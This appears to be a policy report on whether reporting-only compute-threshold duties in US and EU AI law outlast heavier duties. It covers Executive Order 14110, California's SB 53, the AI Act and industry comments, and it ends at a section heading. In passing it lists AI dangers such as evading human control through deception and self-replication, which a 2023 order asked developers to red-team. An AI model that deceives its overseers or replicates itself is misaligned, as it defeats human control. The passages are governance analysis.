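# Do Reporting-Only Compute Triggers Outlast Heavier AI Duties? The Record in the United States and the European Union

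## What is a reporting-only compute trigger, and what counts as survival?

A compute threshold makes a law apply to an AI model, or to the company behind it, once training the model has taken more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, set one at 10^25. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses 10^26, the same as the executive order.

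Laws with similar compute thresholds impose different duties on the developers who cross them. Some require only information, such as a notice to the authorities, a report or a published document. A threshold that triggers only duties of this kind is a reporting-only trigger. Other laws impose substantive duties, which require the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, guard its weights (the trained numerical values that make up the model) or be able to shut it down. Since 2023, politicians in the United States and the EU have repealed, vetoed, postponed and simplified AI rules of both kinds. Whether the lighter duties survived this better, as one might expect because they give companies less to complain about, depends a good deal on how one defines "light" and "survive".

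### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP is a total, like miles travelled, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the chip would need roughly ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

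The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes two ways to estimate the figure. A developer can work from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. Another method uses the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training run. This formula gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

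Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software counts a combined multiply-and-add as one operation while chip specifications usually count it as two, so a careless developer could be off by a factor of two. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, and the Commission does the same.

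Lawmakers like this number mainly because a developer knows it early. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so, as Heim and Koessler point out, the company has to work out the compute before it starts. Tests of what the model can do have to wait until it exists. The count also costs little to produce, and a cloud provider could in principle check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with cost. Using a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, which leaves out most universities and start-ups. The California legislature wrote a similar preference for early knowledge into SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider how far developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, according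 to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

The number of operations matters only as an indicator of risk. Compute predicts a model's loss (its error on the training task), loss tends to track capability, and capability bears on risk, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre co-written by Heim, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think the link between compute and capability has since weakened, because developers now get large gains from work after the main training run and from extra computation when the model answers a question.

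### The line and the duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. Heim and Koessler say that designing such a rule means choosing the risks, the models, the metric, its value and the requirements. A compute threshold settles the metric and the value but leaves the requirements open. They advise pairing cruder metrics with less burdensome and less final requirements. On this view, crossing 10^26 operations is a good reason to ask a developer questions but a poor reason to tell it how to build the model.

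The requirements in the American and European record fall on a scale of five grades.

| Grade | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notify an authority | Notice to the European Commission under the AI Act |
| 2 | Report details | Executive Order 14110 |
| 3 | Publish a safety plan and keep to it | SB 53, for large developers |
| 4 | Submit to outside audit | Audits in Illinois's frontier AI legislation |
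| 5 | Meet set requirements | California's vetoed SB 1047; the EU's systemic-risk duties |

SB 1047 is the easiest example to classify. Critics attacked it for creating new liability, requiring shutdown capabilities and making cloud providers check their customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). Most of the other examples are somewhat difficult to classify.

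The 2023 order appears to require only reporting. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (Federal Register, 2023). It did not oblige companies to run these tests. Heim and Koessler list red-teaming and securing the weights among the order's requirements in their introduction, but later conclude that it mandated neither. They conclude that it still pushed companies strongly towards both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. The scale above is based on what the text obliges a company to do, so the order is grade 2, though its practical effect was probably somewhat greater.

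SB 53 is the hardest case to classify. A large frontier developer, meaning one above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state does not set the framework's standards, but the developer must follow what it has written, which goes beyond disclosure. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has few duties beyond publishing a short transparency report with each new model and reporting critical safety incidents. MultiState, a state policy newsletter, calls SB 53 "largely a transparency law", which seems about right. Grades 1 and 2 are strictly reporting-only. Whether grade 3 counts as light is a judgement call, and it matters because much of the American record since 2025 follows SB 53.

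The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers both light and heavy duties, so it is not a reporting-only trigger. The EU AI Act's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks, and no duty in the table is lighter. But a model above the threshold is also presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

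### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to run 25,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the developer expects 35% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

C = 25,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly seven times the EU threshold and about two-thirds of the American one. The Commission expects the developer to make the estimate before the main training run and to notify it within two weeks of seeing that the model will cross the EU threshold. The notice would give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the systemic-risk duties apply as well. Under SB 53 the developer has no duties for this model, whatever its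 revenue, and it would have had none under the 2023 order's model threshold.

If the company doubles its chips to 50,000, the total becomes about 1.4 × 10^26 and crosses both lines. The EU duties stay the same. In California the company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of using that much compute. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, and it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish the framework, provide summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model. If the 2023 order were still in force, it would call for the reports on training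 plans, weights and test results. The doubled cluster reaches only half of the order's separate line for computing clusters, which was 10^20 operations per second.

Near a threshold, an error in the compute estimate can change which side a run falls on. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. This doesn't affect the smaller run, whose range of 4.8 to 8.8 × 10^25 lies between the two thresholds. The doubled run's range starts at about 9.5 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, but SB 53's definition of a frontier model contains no such allowance. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the smaller run would cross 10^26 if the developer used a further 3.2 × 10^25 on them. That is 47% of the original run, well above the 14% that Heim and Koessler gave in 2024 as the largest usual share for fine-tuning, or the roughly 20% of its budget that Erben and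 colleagues report for DeepSeek's R1 model.

### Arguments for and against light triggers

Supporters of light triggers start from how little governments know. Singer and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, present SB 53 as a model for transparency that generates evidence for later rules to build on. Singer was a lead writer of the California report that informed the law, so he is not a neutral judge, but the argument does not depend on him. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says supporters see the law as a critical first step. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists the bill's sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project.

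The other argument for reporting-only triggers is their low cost. SB 53 lets a developer meet the transparency-report duty with the system card or model card that it may be publishing anyway. The law also covers few companies. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 because they want thresholds to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

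In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, if unevenly. Critics can argue that a law that mostly requires them to continue may not protect anyone much. Erben and colleagues concede that a notice filed before training gives a regulator very little information about the risks of a model that does not exist yet. SB 53's incident reports come later, but the threshold for filing one is high. Theft of model weights, for example, qualifies under the law's first definition of a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Singer and Phillips-Robins themselves worry that this will leave governments short of information.

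Advocates of heavier duties propose controlling training itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a regime, with a compute threshold of 10^26, in which only developers who submit to oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. Like supporters of light triggers, it favors a threshold that covers only a small number of systems, but it differs on what should happen to those systems.

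Two further objections concern evasion and verification. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a frontier model while staying under the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more compute when the model runs. It suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that compensates with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. That possibility is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's view in 2024 that a developer could hardly cut compute without cutting capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has established an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. Cloud providers could do some of the checking, but Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the regulator the legal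 power to obtain the providers' data.

These are good objections to compute thresholds, but weaker objections to light duties, because a heavy duty triggered by the same threshold has both problems and gives developers a stronger reason to stay below it.

The last argument against light triggers is political. Repealing a reporting duty causes no immediate visible harm, and the people who lose by it are mainly the small group of officials and researchers who would have read the reports. Even if companies don't bother to attack such a duty, it may have no defenders. This is conjecture, but it runs against the expectation that light duties last longer.

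### What counts as surviving

A duty is repealed if the authorities ended it after it took effect. It was never in force if it was ended before its start date, for example by a veto. It is postponed if lawmakers moved its start date later, as Colorado's did with a broad AI consumer protection law that used no compute threshold. It is narrowed if it now requires less or covers fewer developers, and extended if it now requires more or covers more developers. It is kept if it has not changed.

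"Kept" is the easiest of these terms to misuse. If nobody tried to remove a duty, its survival is weak evidence that it is durable. A duty may also exist without enforcement. The EU's obligations on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The reach of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate at which the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. An unchanged threshold therefore covers more models each year. If an official raises the threshold, the duty narrows even though its wording stays the same.

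Vetoed bills need separate treatment. SB 1047 never became law, so it is evidence about how hard it is to enact a heavy duty, not about how long one lasts after enactment.

### Legal form and a fair test

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with a signature, as President Trump did with Biden's order in January 2025. An agency rule is harder to undo because the agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and a court can set the repeal aside if the reasons are poor. Congress can annul recent rules more quickly, by simple majorities with the president's signature. A proposed rule that the agency never finished has none of these procedural protections.

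Repealing a statute requires another statute, which both chambers must pass and the president or governor must sign, unless the chambers override a veto. A court may also strike down a state statute, or federal law may displace it, which lawyers call preemption. Changing an EU regulation such as the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission and agreement between the European Parliament and the Council.

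The threshold can be easier to change than the duty. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce redefine which models it covered. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if the Legislature enacts them.

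All this makes the obvious comparisons unreliable. The federal order imposed a lighter duty than SB 53 and was the one rescinded, but it also had the weakest legal form, and the next president opposed it. SB 53 was lighter than SB 1047 and did better, but legislators wrote it after the governor vetoed SB 1047, knowing what he had refused to sign. Legislators often lighten a duty because they expect opposition, so lighter duties tend to be the ones in more political danger.

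A fair test needs a light duty and a heavy duty in the same kind of law, facing the same political shock at about the same time. The AI Act comes close, since it contains both the duty to notify the Commission and the systemic-risk duties, and both went through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act. Even there, the outcome is evidence that a duty's weight affects its survival only if the two duties fared differently. If both survived or both were removed, legal form and timing would explain the outcome just as well.

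## Why did the US federal reporting duty end?

The federal duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked the entire order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The duty was in just one section of a very long order, but its end was not simply incidental, because opponents had been attacking that section in particular for a year. They objected mainly to the statute the administration relied on and the regulation they expected to come next, and much less to the paperwork itself.

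### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A company can hardly apply this definition to a model it has not yet trained, so until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

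A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, that much compute would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

Companies above either threshold had to report, on an ongoing basis, on their training plans, their model weights and the security around both. The duty to report test results depended on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written. Until then, according to the Federal Register text, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to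 report the clusters' location and capacity.

The same section required Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. That duty rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions statute, while the duties on developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act. Most of the legal argument was about the Defense Production Act.

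### The case for using the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that American industry could supply the military. Its best-known powers let the president give government orders priority and support production of scarce goods. The Biden administration used a less familiar power to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had long used it to survey defense suppliers.

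The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2024) how AI fitted this purpose. Makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and more general models could improve their products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, in case it had to stimulate development. It needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause accidents, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military relied on. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities so it could prepare for hostile states or terrorists using them.

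This argument is reasonable for a survey but weaker as the basis for a permanent duty on every developer above a compute threshold, whether or not the developer has any connection with defense. It also differed from what officials had been telling the public. Carrier Management (2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, saying that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that companies "need to meet that bar." But section 4.2 set no safety standard, so a company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day without breaching the section. Buchanan described a reporting duty as if it were a safety standard, which gave some support to those who thought it would lead to one.

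### What Commerce collected

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the relevant models. Secretary Gina Raimondo described the requirement more broadly than the order did. In remarks that the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reproduces, she said companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety data for review.

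Nine months later, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) announced that companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. It did not name the companies or give the number of reports. The bureau believed that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but the duty still operated because it also covered plans to train models.

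A trade association's comments on the later rule suggest what the survey asked. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association asked the bureau to focus less on the concept of a "pause" in development or deployment. It also objected to treating outside evaluators as if they could decide whether a model was suitable for release. The survey therefore appears to have asked when a company would stop and who would make that judgment. A company could answer such questions without adopting a policy on pausing, but it would be awkward to say it had none. Heim and Koessler expected the order to create this kind of informal pressure.

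The law treated the companies' answers as confidential, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in government used them. Confidentiality protected the companies, but it also meant that when the duty came under threat, its supporters had no published finding to cite and could only say that the information was potentially valuable.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey was a one-time request. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a rule on September 11, 2024, to make the reports regular. The rule applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the United States, who conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Fine-tuning counted as training. The bureau left biological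 models to a separate survey, so the rule's reporting trigger did not include the order's lower threshold for them.

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Notify the bureau of covered activity | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
| Answer the bureau's questions | Within 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete filing | Within 14 days |
| Answer requests for clarification | Within 7 days, with extensions possible |
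| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | For each of the next seven quarters |

The quarterly notice was an email. If a company had told the bureau in April 2025 about a run planned for that summer and then trained nothing else of that size, it would have answered one set of detailed questions and sent a short confirmation every quarter until January 2027. The notice alone would be grade 1 on the scale of duties, but the detailed questions made the rule grade 2.

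Those questions could go further than the order. The bureau listed four subjects that it said section 4.2 required companies to cover, but the order contains only the first three, which are training activity, weights and test results. The fourth was other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The rule also allowed questions beyond these four subjects, so a company could reasonably worry that a short list would grow.

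The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is 333 hours each, or about 83 hours a quarter. That looks low for work involving engineers, security staff, testers and lawyers, but the cost would still be small for these companies. At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000, roughly 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler gave as the cost of computation for a single run at the threshold. If the work took ten times as long, it would still cost only about 1% of that amount.

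### What industry asked for

The companies' trade associations accepted the duty but tried to make it lighter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reported that the Chamber's members thought the estimate of hours was too low, and recommended annual reports. The bureau's total implied an average of 333 hours per company if 15 companies, the largest possible number, had to report, and more if fewer did, so the Chamber was wrong to describe 333 hours as the most the bureau expected from each company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days to answer questions. SIIA also preferred one or two reports a year and worried about start-ups, though few start-ups could have paid for a training run above the reporting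 threshold.

All three wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. The Chamber and CCIA asked the bureau to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request government records, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether it would. CCIA and SIIA also objected to sending sensitive details by email. The Defense Production Act already barred the bureau from publishing such information unless the president found that secrecy harmed the national defense. That addressed the fear of disclosure to competitors better than the fear of theft, since a confidentiality clause would not stop a hacker who broke into the bureau's mailbox. SIIA suggested a secure portal, which would have been an easy improvement.

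None of the three asked the bureau to withdraw the rule, and CCIA wrote that it supported the effort to make these models safe and reliable. Trade associations have reasons to be polite to an agency that regulates their members, so the comments may overstate their support. But companies that thought the duty intolerable would probably have said so, and the changes the three requested would have left a working reporting system in place.

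Other commenters debated how to run the reporting system, and some wanted to extend it. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, called the rule a promising first step and asked for a fuller account of companies' safety practices. IAPS, a think tank, feared that quarterly notices would miss sudden breakthroughs, and proposed ad hoc reports and a voluntary channel for employees and third parties to inform the bureau. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) asked on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation for adjustments that would avoid putting open-source models at a disadvantage.

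### The objection to the duty itself

The demand to abolish the duty came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, which called for withdrawal of the rule because it saw the use of the Defense Production Act as an abuse of emergency powers. The foundation had objected from the start. On the day the survey went out, it sued for records of why the administration had invoked the Act, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). The lawsuit did not ask a court to strike down the duty.

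Twenty Republican state attorneys general made a similar case in a letter to Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but does not authorise him to supervise the development of a new technology. They also warned, in a passage quoted by Fox News, that the government could use control over AI for political ends, including censorship in the name of fighting disinformation.

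The fullest public version of the legal argument came at a House subcommittee hearing in March 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes emerging technologies, gave three reasons why the Act could not support section 4.2. First, the United States led the world in AI, so there was no threat to supply. Second, reporting would not have produced more AI even if supply had been threatened. Third, Congress was considering 28 AI bills, and the president was acting before it had decided on them. He later added that the order had "no limiting principle", because a president who could demand secrets from AI developers on this basis could demand them from any emerging industry.

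His point about supply is weaker than it sounds. The Act's information power covers assessments of industrial capability, not only shortages, and the government may want to know whether a product in abundant supply is secure and reliable. His point about limits is better. Nearly every general technology has some military use, and if that is enough to justify ongoing reports, it is hard to say which industry would be exempt. The most likely reply is that a study does not have to cover every industry just because it could, and that the 10^26 threshold kept this one narrow. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

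Democrats at the hearing mostly defended the order on other grounds. Representative Gerald Connolly argued that Congress had left a vacuum. He said it had passed only 31 laws in its current two-year term, half of which named post offices, and none of its AI bills had become law. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that the administration had turned to the Act because Congress had not acted, and that critics were confusing accountability with surveillance. Both gave reasons a president might want to act alone, but neither showed that the statute allowed it. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) came closer to addressing this problem. It supported the reports and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly, but Congress did not do so.

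Although Section 4.2 of the order required only reporting, some critics described a much heavier duty. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that developers had to "submit to government-run red teaming", but the section required only the results of the companies' own tests. The subcommittee's chair, Representative Nancy Mace, said that companies had to share their most valuable secrets with Commerce "on a daily basis". The order called for "ongoing" reporting, and the later proposed rule called for quarterly notices. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, also described the section as imposing testing as well as reporting requirements.

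Mace had a stronger point about security. She cited John Villasenor of Brookings, who had warned that a central list of computing clusters could give a foreign adversary a list of targets. She also noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. When she asked whether Commerce could keep the reports safe, Turner Lee said yes but had no time to explain why. Better storage would reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the purpose of the duty is to collect the information in one place.

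### January 2025

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and stop the use of AI to censor Americans. The 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise to cancel it, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and forced left-wing ideas on the technology. Neither statement dealt with compute thresholds or reports to the Commerce Department.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. It listed by title and rescinded nearly 80 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from immigration to climate. It contains no section-by-section assessment of Executive Order 14110.

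Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify actions that conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. The administration could therefore keep individual parts of Biden's program, and it kept one, described below, but it did not rebuild the reporting duty in 2025.

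AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an archive entry based on a copy from November 2024, lists the proposed rule as not finalised, and the Biden administration did not finalise it in its remaining weeks. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule is not binding. For this comparison, the duty in the order counts as repealed and the quarterly system as never in force.

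Finishing the rule sooner might not have saved the reporting duty. Under the Congressional Review Act, the new Congress could use a fast procedure to overturn rules that agencies had completed since about August 2024. The bureau proposed its rule in September, so any final version could have been overturned this way. To finish before the cutoff, the bureau would have had to start the rulemaking in early 2024 instead of relying on the survey for most of the year. Even then, the new administration could have begun the slower process of repeal. The revocation withdrew the president's instruction to use the Defense Production Act's information power on AI developers, but it left the Act itself unchanged.

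### Did the duty fall for its own sake?

The new administration's explanations concerned regulation in general. In a fact sheet from January 23, 2025, the White House criticized unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies that developed and deployed AI. That could include section 4.2, which held the order's most direct demands on developers, but the fact sheet did not single it out. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described Biden's order as a forerunner of an onerous regulatory regime. On that reasoning, even a modest duty is objectionable because of what might follow it, so making the duty lighter would not remove the objection.

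The specific attacks came from Trump's allies, namely Mace, the attorneys general and the free-market groups. The attacks show that Republicans knew about the reporting duty and that influential ones opposed it, but not that the duty caused the revocation. Trump had already promised to cancel the order before Commerce collected its first report, and he would very probably have done so even without section 4.2. It is harder to say what would have happened if section 4.2 had been the whole order. The legal objections would have applied just as much, but Trump might not have made a campaign promise to cancel an obscure order about reports from 15 companies.

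Two other policies from the same period help separate the effect of a duty's burden from the effect of the change of president. The first, the AI Diffusion Rule, was an export control that used the same compute threshold but restricted what companies could do, a much heavier burden than reporting. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule mainly limited where companies could send advanced chips. It also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

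On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies would have had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The restrictions on chips drew far more attention than those on weights. A heavy requirement and a light one, both tied to 10^26, ended within four months of each other. The heavy one outlasted the revocation of Executive Order 14110 by those few months because it was issued under export control law and did not depend on the order. But it was easier to rescind than an ordinary agency rule, because export control rules are exempt from most of the usual notice-and-comment requirements.

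The guidance on the government's own use of AI outlasted the reporting duty, though in revised form. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and apply minimum safeguards to uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems, assess their impact and stop using those that failed to comply. These substantive duties were heavier than anything in section 4.2. Executive Order 14179 required a revision within 60 days, and the office issued a replacement in April 2025. The new memorandum emphasized rapid adoption more and merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI. It kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, and the requirements to test systems and assess their impact before use.

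The guidance on federal agencies' use of AI was rewritten and somewhat narrowed, while the lighter reporting duty on companies ended. One reason the guidance survived is that it bound agencies, so a president who wanted less regulation of business could keep it without contradicting himself. Another is that Congress had required such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed in his first term, and revoking Biden's order did not remove that requirement. No statute required Commerce to collect reports from developers.

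## Did only the light duties survive in the EU and South Korea?

The European Union wrote its reporting duty into legislation, which gave it the protection that Biden's order lacked. The EU also attached heavier duties to the same compute threshold. A political drive to simplify EU law in 2025 and 2026 left both the duty to notify the Commission and these heavier duties unchanged. Most of the duties that lawmakers postponed or trimmed had no compute threshold, and some were quite light.

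### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Comparing a new model with the best existing ones takes time and judgement, so the Act adds the 10^25 presumption as a shortcut. The Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

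Under Article 52, the procedure begins with the provider, the Act's word for the company that puts the model on the market. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but the Commission's *General FAQ* states that they are not exempt from this one.

If the provider uses the notice to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

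If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, Article 52 lets it designate the model anyway. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It then applies the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. In an answer about AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations could therefore be designated if, say, thousands of European businesses ran software agents on it.

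The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets. This list is the only part of the procedure that outsiders are sure to see, and the American survey of 2024 had no equivalent.

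If the Commission changes the 10^25 threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is "currently under review". Raising it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, would release a model trained with 6.8 × 10^25 operations from the duty to notify and every other duty that follows from the presumption, because the Act ties them all to one number. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but it would have to identify the model itself.

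### What Article 55 adds

The notice requires a calculation, some supporting evidence and an email, while the duties in Article 55 require permanent teams. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the models' development or use, and secure the models and their physical infrastructure. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

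Of these, only incident reporting looks like a reporting duty. Mitigation is the most demanding, because a provider that finds a dangerous capability has to act on it.

Article 55 is short and broadly worded. The detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The relevant part is the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as the Future of Life Institute titles its copy. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk it will not accept, and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. In most cases it must also let outside evaluators test the model. On the five-grade scale, the 10^25 threshold therefore leads to grade 5, and the code adds a good deal of grade 4.

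The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Theft of the model's weights counts as a serious breach in itself, unlike under SB 53's first definition of a critical safety incident.

Companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply. The Commission published the full list of signatories in August 2025, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter issue from early February 2026, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and IBM among the signatories and notes that Meta was still absent.

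xAI made an odd choice if one expects companies to mind heavy duties most. It signed only the safety and security chapter and said it would meet the transparency and copyright rules by other means. The safety chapter is much the most demanding of the three, while the transparency chapter mostly asks for documentation. xAI's quarrel was probably with the copyright chapter, so this is not evidence that it found documentation intolerable. It does suggest that a duty's weight is a poor guide to which duties a company will fight. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities may lose less by promising to continue than by disclosing what it trained them on.

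### The campaign for a pause

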